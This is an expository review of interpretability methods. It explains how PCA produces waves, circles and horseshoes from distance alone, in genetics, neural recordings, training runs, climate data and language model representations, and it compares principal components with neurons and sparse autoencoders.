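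*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that such spikes are not enough to show that a model has learned useful number structure, although research in 2024 and 2025 took them as evidence of it. The spikes appear in every model tested, in older word vectors, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often, and this alone makes the counts periodic.

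Fu and colleagues tested whether models had learned more than that by training probes to predict a number's remainder from its vector. They scored the probes from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Probes on a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 96 for telling odd from even and 85 for the last digit. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text scored close to 0, even though the LSTM had a larger spike at period 10.

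The mathematics explains how this can happen. Fu and colleagues prove that the strength of the spike depends only on how far apart the average vectors for the ten last digits are. It ignores how widely the numbers within each group scatter. They use a simple construction in which a number $n$ with last digit $r$ and remaining digits $m$ gets the value

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

With $A = 1$ and $B = 0$, each last digit has its own value, so a person can read the digit off. With $A = B = 1$, the numbers 18, 27 and 36 all get the value 9, so nobody can recover their last digits from it. The spikes at period 10 and its harmonics are equally strong in both cases.

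Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is. The spikes remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. When they instead swapped numbers between texts, the probes' score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. The spikes therefore come from how common each number is, while the structure that probes can read depends on how numbers relate to the text around them. That structure is only evidence that the information is present, not that the model uses it. But the original model learned long additions much faster than the one trained on random numbers, which suggests that the structure helps.

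### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested how Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, uses Fourier structure to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper found that the model adds the numbers in the ordinary way, 8 + 6 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. Although the model arranges the months in a circle, it does not turn this circle by six places, as the clock algorithm would.

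They discovered this by swapping parts of activations between prompts. For each task, they searched for a projection onto a few dimensions (eight for months) where swapping in another prompt's scores changed the answer as predicted. PCA would have chosen the directions with the most variance, which may not affect the answer. They then took the scores for the prompt "6+8=" from the middle of the network and inserted them into a question about months. The model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Inserting the scores from the August question into an addition problem often made the model output 14.

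The sum itself is stored as angles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. To add 8 and 6 with period 10, 8 becomes 288° and 6 becomes 216°. They add up to 504°, which is the same angle as 144° and represents a last digit of 4. The longer periods distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. Feucht and colleagues found these directions by training probes on addition, then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. This worked only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal, so it is weaker evidence of what the model normally does.

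Removing units gave stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 units, about 0.2% of those in one layer, that write to the directions that carry the sum. Each unit responds with one of the six periods. Setting these 28 units to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other units to zero cut it only to 86%. Removing just the two units with period 2 made the model confuse the right answer with its neighbours, as one would expect if those units distinguish odd from even.

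The model does represent months in a circle, but at the position where it gives its answer, the circle becomes clear only several layers after the addition. Someone who looked only at the circle would have labelled the axes correctly but inferred the wrong algorithm. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, and other models may do the whole task differently.

### Filters in a model of turbulence

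Convolutions are the natural place to look for Fourier structure, since a convolution multiplies each frequency in its input by a fixed number. *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure* (Subel, Guan and colleagues, 2022) studies a network used in simulations of turbulent flow. These simulations divide the fluid into grid cells and miss swirls smaller than a cell, so the network estimates the effect of those swirls on the rest of the flow.

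The network has about a million parameters, most of them in roughly 40,000 kernels, which are five-by-five tables of convolution weights. A kernel's 25 numbers have no obvious meaning, but their Fourier transform shows which sizes of swirl the kernel lets through. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (¼, ½, ¼) is a low-pass filter, which leaves a constant signal unchanged and removes one that alternates between 1 and −1. The kernel (−¼, ½, −¼) does the opposite and is a high-pass filter. According to Rice University's *Scientific AI's 'black box' is no match for 200-year-old method*, the trained kernels are a combination of low-pass filters, high-pass filters and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction.

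Pedram Hassanzadeh, who led the work, says that physicists recognise these filters at once. This helps the people who use such models, because they already think about turbulence in terms of scales. But his claim is an impression from conversations, and nobody reports testing whether physicists can predict the network's behaviour from its filters. The three categories are also broad. Almost any small kernel passes some frequencies more easily than others, so it would help to know how many untrained, random kernels also fit these categories.

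Subel and colleagues applied the analysis to retraining the network for a different flow. More than 99% of the kernels stayed similar, and the new filters matched the differences between the spectra of the two flows. Retraining the layers closest to the input worked best, contrary to the usual advice, and their method can identify the best layers in advance. Successful retraining supports the analysis as a guide to which layers matter, but it does not test whether each filter plays the role its name suggests. One could test that by removing all the kernels of one type and checking whether the errors appear at the scales those kernels let through.

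A follow-up on ocean turbulence, *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models* (2025), found the same types of filter in networks for several kinds of flow. Some kernels let through several separate ranges of scales and don't fit a single category. The paper concludes that sorting kernels into groups is a starting point but doesn't fully explain how they process information at different scales.

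## Which patterns in a PCA plot are produced by the method?

PCA often produces waves even though its formula, unlike the Fourier transform's, contains none. This happens when the similarity between data points depends mainly on how far apart they are in space or time, which is common for data from maps and recordings. Researchers have taken the resulting gradients and waves for traces of ancient migrations and for rhythms in the brain.

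### Positions on a ring

Suppose $N$ villages lie at equal distances around a lake, and a table $X$ has one row of measurements for each. Take the inner product of two rows as the similarity of the two villages. The table of all similarities is then $K = XX^\top$, and putting in the singular value decomposition $X = UDV^\top$ gives

$$K = UD^2U^\top.$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $K$. Multiplying each one by the square root of its eigenvalue gives $UD$, the PCA scores. So anyone who knows the similarities can draw the PCA plot without knowing what the columns of $X$ measure.

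Now suppose that the similarity of two villages depends only on how many places apart they are, and call it $c_m$ for villages $m$ places apart. Each row of $K$ is then the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant. Multiplying a list of numbers by it is a convolution, and waves are eigenvectors of every convolution. The eigenvalues are the Fourier coefficients of the similarities. Going $m$ places clockwise or anticlockwise gives the same similarity, so the sine parts cancel, and the eigenvalue for the wave with $k$ cycles is

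$$\lambda_k = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} c_m\cos(2\pi km/N).$$

The similarities appear only in the eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are the same waves for every ring of $N$ villages.

With four villages and similarities of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the table is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The eigenvalue of 2 belongs to the constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which describes what all the villages have in common. PCA removes this pattern when it subtracts the column means. The two eigenvalues of 1 belong to a cosine, (1, 0, −1, 0), and a sine, (0, 1, 0, −1). After scaling, the villages' scores are (0.71, 0), (0, 0.71), (−0.71, 0) and (0, −0.71), so the points lie on a circle in the same order as around the lake. Because the eigenvalues are equal, software may turn the axes by any angle,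 but the circle stays the same.

If the similarities were 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the eigenvalues would be 3.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the plot would show the same circle with a smaller radius. The circle would appear whether the measurements were of dialects, genes or rainfall. Larger rings also have waves that complete two, three or more cycles around the ring. When similarity falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two components still form a circle.

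### Positions on a line

A line has ends, so its table of similarities is not quite circulant, but the result is similar. For example, suppose three villages lie along a road, with a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the two ends. After centring, the components are (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1), with eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.42. PC1 runs from one end of the road to the other. PC2 separates the middle village from the two ends, so the three points form an arch, which many researchers call a horseshoe.

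The distances between the points explain the arch. Each village has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the squared distance between two villages is 2 minus twice their similarity. Neighbours are therefore 1 apart, and the ends are 1.22 apart. On a straight line the ends would be 2 apart, so the points must form a bend. PC2 describes that bend, which appears even if the villages differ only in their position along the road.

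With many villages, the first two components are close to half a cosine cycle and a full one. If PC1 is proportional to $u = \cos\theta$, then PC2 is proportional to

$$\cos 2\theta = 2u^2 - 1,$$

which is a parabola. The two components are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, but anyone who knows a village's PC1 score can calculate its PC2 score.

### Waves on genetic maps

From the late 1970s, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to summarise how gene frequencies vary across continents. They mapped each component's scores in colour and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations.

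Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, simulated populations on a square grid that exchanged migrants with their neighbours at a constant rate. No population expanded or moved across the grid. PC1 still showed a gradient across the whole area, and PC2 showed a perpendicular gradient. PC3 was usually shaped like a saddle and PC4 like a mound or a bowl. PCA maps of real human genetic data resembled these shapes, so those maps were not good evidence for specific migrations.

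The number of significant components is also a misleading guide to the number of underlying causes. In another simulation, the researchers sampled 50 individuals from a row of 100 populations. A standard test found 12 statistically significant components, although the populations differed only in their position along the row. The test correctly detected structure in the data, but all 12 components reflected that single difference.

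The components can still be useful. Novembre and Stephens also analysed greenish warblers, birds whose populations form a ring around the Tibetan plateau. Where the two ends of the ring meet, in Siberia, the birds don't interbreed, so genetically the ring behaves like a line. PC1 followed the birds' position along this line, and plotting PC2 against PC1 gave a horseshoe. PC1 can therefore help show where a bird comes from, but PC2 is not in itself evidence of a second event in the birds' history.

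Medical geneticists use components in a similar way, to correct for ancestry when they search for genes linked to a disease. The components must describe well where people's ancestors lived, but they don't have to show how those ancestors migrated there. Novembre and Stephens suggest that squares or other functions of the first components might work as well as later components, which makes sense if PC2 is nearly a function of PC1.

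Real expansions can also produce gradients. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* (2012) describes later work by François and colleagues, who simulated early farmers spreading across Europe and mixing with hunter-gatherers. The main gradient was often perpendicular to the expansion. The researchers attribute this to allele surfing, in which a gene variant becomes common by chance at the front of an expansion and spreads with it. So even when we know an expansion took place, we can't infer its direction from the gradient alone.

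McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, shows that the positions of samples on a PCA plot follow from the average time since each pair of genomes last had a common ancestor. Two histories with the same average times therefore have the same expected plot, even if one involved steady migration and the other a sudden mixing of populations. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, try to reduce this problem by modelling how similarity falls with distance as part of the PCA. This corrects for the waves that distance alone would produce and makes other patterns easier to see.

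### Neural recordings without oscillations

Neuroscientists often record many neurons over time and use PCA to find a few time courses that describe most of the activity. In 2023, Maxwell Shinn showed that these time courses can oscillate even when none of the recorded signals do. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) explains that this happens when the signals are smooth and shifted in time relative to one another.

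*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) derives the effect for small shifts. Suppose every neuron fires in a single pulse with the same shape, $z(t)$. Neuron $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a time shift $\tau_i$, so its activity is

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Without the shifts, one component would describe every neuron. The shifts add a second component shaped like the slope of the pulse, $z'$. This slope is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls, so the second component looks like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add another component shaped like the slope of $z'$, which looks like a faster wave.

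The effect is large enough to see. If the pulse is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and the shifts have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the second component has roughly an eighth of the variance of the first. According to the paper, shifts are unavoidable when researchers combine neurons from different recording sessions. In its data from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading component, and the paper concludes that these two components are probably artefacts.

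Large shifts can make PCA produce waves even from a jagged signal. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a signal from 50 random levels and made 1,000 copies, shifting each by a random amount and wrapping the end around to the beginning. PCA returned sines and cosines. This happens because random shifts make every position in the signal statistically alike, so the covariance matrix is approximately circulant. Its eigenvalues depend only on the strengths of the waves in the original signal, not their phases. Randomly shifted copies of the spike 4, 0, 0, 0 therefore have the same covariance matrix as those of the dip −2, 2, 2, 2, and PCA gives the same components for both.

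Dyer and Kording conclude that any result of this kind is "compatible with a large family of potential realities". They suggest methods whose assumptions fit the data better, such as models that can recognise the same pulse at different times. But more specialised methods have their own biases, and they cite work showing that jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in neural activity, can find rotations in data that have none.

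### Random walks and training runs

In a random walk, each step goes in a random direction, independent of the earlier steps. If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two points on the walk is then roughly proportional to the number of steps between them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to such a walk. Each position is the running total of the steps so far, and adding up random steps strengthens slow waves more than fast ones. For a walk of $n$ steps, the eigenvalue of component $k$ is

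$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\,[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2},$$

where the approximation holds for components with $k$ much smaller than $n$. The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ is $\pi^2/6$, so in a long walk the component's share of the variance is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

For a random walk in many dimensions, PC1 explains 61% of the variance, PC2 explains 15%, and the first 12 components together explain about 95%. A table of explained variance therefore makes a simulated walk of 1,000 steps through 10,000 dimensions look almost low-dimensional, even though every step goes in a new direction.

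The plots are equally misleading. At step $t$, the score on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. PC1 moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, while PC2 crosses its range and returns. Plotting PC2 against PC1 gives the same parabola as the road. Other pairs of components form Lissajous curves, the paths of a point whose coordinates are both waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that these curves closely matched the projections of their simulated walk.

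This affects how people read plots of neural network training. Researchers save a network's weights at regular intervals, treat each set as a point and apply PCA to the points. Earlier work had noted that most of the variance lies in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied the method to a linear model and to ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. In both cases, the shares of variance resembled those of a random walk with drift, in which every step includes a small push in one fixed direction. The first component captures the drift, and the remaining components look like those of an ordinary random walk. A high share of variance in the first two components therefore may not mean that training follows a simple path.

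Training isn't random, since the networks get better at their tasks, but the smooth curve isn't evidence that the weights moved in only a few directions. A random walk also has a turning point in PC2 halfway through, so a turning point there isn't enough to show that a new stage of training began. A researcher who suspects a new stage should check whether something measured separately, such as the error on a particular task, changes at the same time.

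### Named patterns in the climate

Climate scientists apply PCA to maps of quantities such as air pressure and call the resulting spatial patterns empirical orthogonal functions. Some have well-known names, such as the North Atlantic Oscillation. In *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026) warn that the patterns are distinct from the physical processes scientists use them to describe.

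Components with similar variances can swap places. In a reconstruction of past winter weather over the North Atlantic, the second component is the East Atlantic pattern, with 14.9% of the variance, and the third is the Scandinavian pattern, with 11.5%. One climate model simulation had them in the same order, but another simulation with the same model reversed them. A scientist who compared the second components of the two simulations would have been comparing different patterns.

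Two patterns over the South Pacific differ by about one percentage point in the variance they explain. Shields and colleagues checked how often simulations put them in the opposite order from the reconstruction of real weather. One model did so in 93% of its simulations and another in none, although these figures depend strongly on which simulations are included. Random swapping would give about 50%, so the first model apparently has a consistently different order. Its figure fell to 43%, close to chance, when the researchers subtracted the average of all its simulations to remove their shared response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

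Shields and colleagues also tested whether the patterns stay the same over time. They ran PCA on sixteen overlapping 100-year periods between 1850 and 2100 in each of three simulations, and correlated the maps from different periods. At least 88% of the correlations were above 0.8 in every simulation for the North Atlantic Oscillation, compared with only 30–44% for the Scandinavian pattern. This is a reason to trust the North Atlantic Oscillation more than the Scandinavian pattern, at least as a stable description of the data.

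One remedy is to project new data onto fixed patterns taken from observations, so that the components can't swap. This works well for simulations of the recent past but less well for past or future climates, where the patterns may differ. Rotating the components can make them more compact, but the results still depend on which part of the globe the scientist includes.

### Uneven sampling

PCA finds the directions in which the rows of a table vary most, so the result depends on how many rows come from each place. When the villages around the lake were sampled equally, the two components had the same variance and no preferred direction. If a researcher instead samples the first and third villages three times each and the other two once each, PC1 runs between the first and third villages and holds 75% of the variance, although the similarities between the villages haven't changed.

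Uneven sampling can also suggest a false history by making a population look like a mixture of two others. Suppose three populations differ equally from one another, so that they form an equilateral triangle, and people within each population are identical. A geneticist samples ten people from the first, ten from the second and one from the third. PC1 runs from the first population to the second and holds 87.5% of the variance. The third population lies exactly halfway between them on PC1, where an even mixture of the two would also lie. Only PC2, with 12.5% of the variance, shows that the third population is different. With equal samples, PC1 and PC2 would each hold 50%, so there would be no reason to keep PC1 and drop PC2.

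A map of PC1 alone would hide this mistake. The geneticist could check for it by drawing the same number of people from each population and repeating the PCA. The third population has only one person, so equal samples would contain one person each, but removing people from the larger groups would still show how much the components depend on them.

The same applies to training runs. If a researcher saves a network's weights every 100 steps at first and every 10,000 steps later, early training fills more of the table and has more influence on the components.

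### Months and years in language models

The shapes described so far need no special cause, because distance alone can produce them, but the distances themselves may be interesting. In language models, the activations for the months of the year form a circle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) explains this circle with the same mathematics that explains the ring of villages.

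They begin with word vectors, whose inner products roughly reproduce a table of how often words appear near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, the entry is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words close together in a text, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The entry is 0 for a pair that occurs together as often as unrelated words would, and 0.67 for a pair that occurs together twice that often.

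The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means the table entry for two months depends only on the time between them, so April and June are as closely associated as October and December. Karkada and colleagues found that this holds well in Wikipedia. The table for the twelve months is therefore nearly circulant.

Their Proposition 1 gives the PCA coordinates of $N$ words that are evenly spaced around a ring. If $x_i$ is the position of word $i$, running from −1 to 1 around the ring, the coordinates are

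$$\sqrt{\tfrac2N}\,\Big[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos(\pi x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin(\pi x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos(2\pi x_i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin(2\pi x_i),\ \dots\Big].$$

The numbers $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the Fourier coefficients of the function that relates similarity to distance. The result holds only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the table of co-occurrences. For $N = 4$ and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the first two coordinates place the villages on the circle of radius 0.71.

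The association between two months of the year falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. If it falls by a factor of 2.7 over half a year, the pair of waves that completes one cycle a year has 3.7 times the variance of the pair that completes two, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle. A third component adds one wave from the faster pair, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

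Historical years lie on a line, so their vectors form an open curve, and the faster waves appear as ripples along it. Karkada and colleagues found small kinks in the curve at the two world wars. They attribute the kinks to the many Wikipedia articles about the wars, which break the symmetry between years. We can therefore learn more about history from the kinks than from the smooth curve.

A linear probe can predict the year from the activations because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. A successful probe therefore doesn't mean that PCA would find a single axis for time.

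### How well the theory fits real models

Karkada and colleagues tested the predictions on word vectors they trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They used the text to estimate how quickly association falls with time, then used the formulas to predict the curves. The theory predicted the shapes and relative sizes of the waves well but usually got their absolute size wrong. The proofs apply only to word vectors, so the match with Gemma is an experimental result.

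Some components had nothing to do with time or place. The word vector for "May" was out of position because "may" is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when they computed the components. In Gemma, the distortion faded when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. For the names of US states, Gemma's first component, which has the most variance, mainly separated names that the model splits into two pieces, such as "New York", from names that it keeps whole. The researchers skipped this component when comparing the others with the map.

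The circle of months doesn't depend on months appearing together in the text. In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in the co-occurrence table to zero, as if no two months were associated. They then computed new 1,000-dimensional word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months still formed a circle in the right order.

The other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and words such as "beach" do the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Many seasonal words produce large eigenvalues, and changing 144 of the table's 625 million entries hardly affects the corresponding eigenvectors. The researchers changed the table for word vectors but did not retrain a language model on edited text, so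 a language model's circle is less certain to survive.

This is good evidence that the circle reflects how people write about the seasons, but it is not evidence that a model uses the circle to calculate. Llama, for example, also arranges the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it adds months as ordinary numbers.

### Choosing a null model

A null model can show which of these patterns need a special explanation. The researcher simulates data without the structure of interest, applies the same PCA and checks whether the pattern still appears. The simulated data must keep the ordinary features that could produce the pattern, such as similarity between neighbours.

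A common null model shuffles the values in each column separately, but this also destroys the smoothness of the data. After such a shuffle, PC1 of the 1,000-step random walk would hold only about 0.2% of the variance. The original 61% would then look like overwhelming evidence of structure, although the walk is completely random. A better null model for a training run takes the actual steps, reverses each one with probability one half, and adds them up again. This preserves the sizes of the steps but removes any consistent drift. If PC1 holds much more of the variance in the real run than in these simulated ones, the weights probably drifted consistently in some direction.

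*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to influenza. It finds that the virus's evolution is consistent with a random walk in many dimensions, even though two-dimensional maps of flu strains, based on how antibodies react to them, fit the data well. The paper compares the data with 10,000 simulated random walks for each of several numbers of dimensions, and a walk in only a few dimensions was very unlikely to have produced them. The test relies on the fact that squared distance grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps when there are many dimensions, but varies much more when there are few. When the original measurements are available, the paper also suggests splitting them in two and testing the components from one part on the other.

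For genetic maps, the simulations of steady migration serve as the null model. If two species have nearly the same PC1 and PC2 maps, that is weak evidence that they migrated together. Novembre and Stephens compared ten independent simulations and found roughly equivalent maps in about 10 of the 45 pairs, so such a match occurs by chance in more than a fifth of cases.

The circle of months passes a test of this kind. PCA does not use the names of the months, and twelve points can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million different orders, ignoring direction, so random labels would almost never fall in calendar order. The same calculation with number words instead of seasonal words did not put the months in order. Both results support the claim that the text contains information about the calendar.

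## Do principal components explain a network better than neurons or sparse features?

PCA is one of several ways to choose which directions in a layer to study. The simplest alternative is to study individual neurons, which needs no new coordinates. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, which learns many more directions than PCA can provide. Principal components have done better than neurons in an image classifier and mostly worse than sparse autoencoders in language models, but both results depend on what the researchers measured.

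### Components and neurons in AlexNet

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with single neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They argue that single neurons are poor axes because AlexNet spreads each representation over many of them.

Directions in activation space can't be viewed directly, so the researchers illustrated each one with a row of image patches. They ran photographs through the network, recorded one activation vector from each, and applied PCA to the results. Then they picked points along each component, between the lowest and highest scores in the data, and found an image patch whose activation was closest to each point. Placed side by side, the patches show what changes along the component. They made similar rows for single neurons.

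Dey and colleagues also found that 42 principal components held 80% of the variance in fc1, the first of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Reaching 80% with neurons took the 2,782 with the highest variance, out of 4,096. PCA was guaranteed to need no more directions than neurons, because no other 42 perpendicular directions can hold more variance than the first 42 components. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons' activity is strongly correlated.

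However, the count of 2,782 overstates how many neurons a person would need to study, because it credits each neuron only with its own variance. In the limb example, arm length accounts for 50% of the total variance by itself, but for 82% when it is also used to predict leg length, close to PC1's 90%. Correlated neurons can predict one another in the same way, so a much smaller number might be enough to account for most of the layer's variance.

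Finally, the researchers removed directions from each layer, starting with those of highest variance, and measured how well AlexNet still classified photographs. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components than when they removed neurons, so the network depends on the leading components. But removing 42 components from fc1 takes away 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons takes away much less. Removing equal amounts of variance would show whether the components matter more than their variance alone would suggest.

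### What the shuffling test measures

To measure interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of each row of pictures, one in the right order and one shuffled. The participants had to choose the version that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

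The researchers reason that people who can't tell the ordered row from the shuffled one can't have understood the direction. Even if that is right, passing the test doesn't show that they have understood it. If the patches became bluer, busier and rounder from left to right, most people could pick out the ordered row, but they might have no name for this mixture and no idea what the network uses it for.

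A direction with a clear name could also fail the test. A neuron that responds only to dog faces might produce a long series of unrelated patches followed by a few dogs, and shuffling that row would make it only slightly less orderly. The test favours properties that change gradually over those that are either present or absent.

It may also favour directions with high variance. In fc1, the first 42 components have on average 66 times the variance of the 2,782 neurons, so activations spread about eight times as far along them. The patches at the two ends of a component therefore probably differ more, and patches that differ more are easier to put in order.

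Random directions within the subspace spanned by the first 42 components would be a useful control, because on average they have the same variance as the components. If participants could order the pictures equally well for random directions, that would support studying the subspace but not naming PCA's particular axes.

The evidence also comes from a single old network, AlexNet. The online demonstration shows components for three newer image networks, but it shows neurons only for AlexNet, and the paper's advice covers only "networks like AlexNet".

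### Filters with known properties

Researchers can test more directly whether PCA finds meaningful axes if they already know which axes it should find. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) built an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes. The filters differed in the frequency, angle and phase of the stripes, where phase means whether dark or light comes first.

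In this earlier study, the researchers generated a picture for each point instead of looking for a patch with a nearby activation. If $a$ is the target point and $a'_{ij}$ is the activation at position $(i, j)$ of a picture $I$ with $w \times h$ positions, they adjusted the picture to achieve

$$\max_I\ \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{i,j}\frac{a\cdot a'_{ij}}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a'_{ij}\rVert}.$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the target and the activation at one position, so it measures only direction. For the target (3, 4), an activation of (6, 8) gets a perfect score even though it is twice as long. The distance in the later study also depends on length.

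PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether the researchers kept three components or six. ICA found all three. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding, a non-linear method, found none. The researchers suggest that PCA missed angle because its components must be perpendicular, while ICA's need not be.

ICA normally starts from PCA's components, so the three-component versions of the two methods used the same three-dimensional subspace. PCA had kept the information about angle, but none of its axes showed it clearly.

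Dey and colleagues then studied InceptionV1, an image classifier whose early neurons other researchers had sorted by hand. They took seven properties to look for from that work: the three stripe properties and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in each of the first two layers, while PCA found five in the first and six in the second. This time PCA found angle in both layers but missed frequency in the first, so it doesn't seem to have a general problem with angles.

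The researchers interpreted the pictures themselves, knowing which properties they hoped to see, and they warn that this could cause confirmation bias. The result would be stronger if people who had not seen the list of properties had described the pictures. Even so, ICA did at least as well as PCA in every comparison, as it did with word vectors.

### More features than dimensions

PCA may fail to separate a network's features because its components are perpendicular, and a space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ perpendicular directions. A layer with 256 units therefore has at most 256 components, however much data the researcher collects.

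According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. In a space of 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, so they are nearly perpendicular. Such a space can hold thousands of directions with little overlap between most pairs. The network can then tell the properties apart fairly well as long as only a few are present at once.

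PCA can mix features even when there are only two. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be directions of length 1 for "dog" and "wolf", with a cosine of $c$ between them. Suppose that their strengths vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix is then $C = f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top$, and

$$C(f_1+f_2) = (1+c)(f_1+f_2), \qquad C(f_1-f_2) = (1-c)(f_1-f_2).$$

With $c = 0.6$, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. PC1 is "dog plus wolf" and holds 80% of the variance, and PC2 is "dog rather than wolf". Both are easy to name, but neither is the network's direction for dog or for wolf. A pure dog activation of strength 1 has components of 0.89 and 0.45 along the two axes, but only one non-zero coefficient when written in terms of the original features. If the two features were perpendicular, the eigenvalues would be equal and PCA's choice of axes would be arbitrary. PCA recovers independent features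 reliably only if they are perpendicular and have different variances.

PCA cannot give each of three features its own axis in two dimensions. If the features are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, and exactly one is active at a time, each equally often, the variance is 0.5 in every direction. PCA then cannot distinguish the feature directions from any others. A sparse autoencoder with three directions could describe every activation with one nonzero number. Standard ICA would not solve the problem. It doesn't require directions to be at right angles, but it still finds no more directions than there are dimensions.

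Sparsity can distort features too. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate features for "mammal" and "pig" would need both to describe a pig. It can use one instead of two by adding the mammal direction to its pig feature and leaving "mammal" inactive for pigs. The feature that seems to mean "mammal" then responds only to mammals other than pigs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call this feature absorption in *SAEBench*. In one of their examples, a feature for words that start with S responds to 95% of such words and misses the rest for no obvious reason. PCA doesn't encourage absorption, because its objective doesn't favor having fewer non-zero scores.

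### PCA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

SAEBench is a set of eight tests that its creators ran on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They included PCA for comparison by writing it in the same form. A simple sparse autoencoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_Ex+b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_Dz+b_D$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where the second term penalises the sum of the feature strengths. For PCA, with the mean activation $\mu$ and the loadings in $V$, the two steps are

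$$z = V^\top(x-\mu), \qquad \hat x = Vz+\mu.$$

Karvonen and colleagues computed the principal components from 200 million activations and kept all of them. This version of PCA rebuilds every activation perfectly, but it uses nearly every component for each one. Gemma-2-2B, the small language model in most of their tests, has 2,304 dimensions, so describing one activation takes about 2,300 scores. The sparse autoencoders used between 20 and 1,000 features at a time, from sets of up to 65,000, and rebuilt the activations less accurately.

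Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a few directions are enough to detect a concept, using 35 yes-or-no tasks such as recognising a positive product review or the profession described in a biography. For each task, they picked the $K$ directions whose average values differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on those alone. Raw coordinates reached only 65% accuracy, and all the sparse autoencoders did significantly better. The autoencoders' lead over PCA grew substantially as $K$ rose from 1 to 5. The researchers think sparse autoencoders may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several features.

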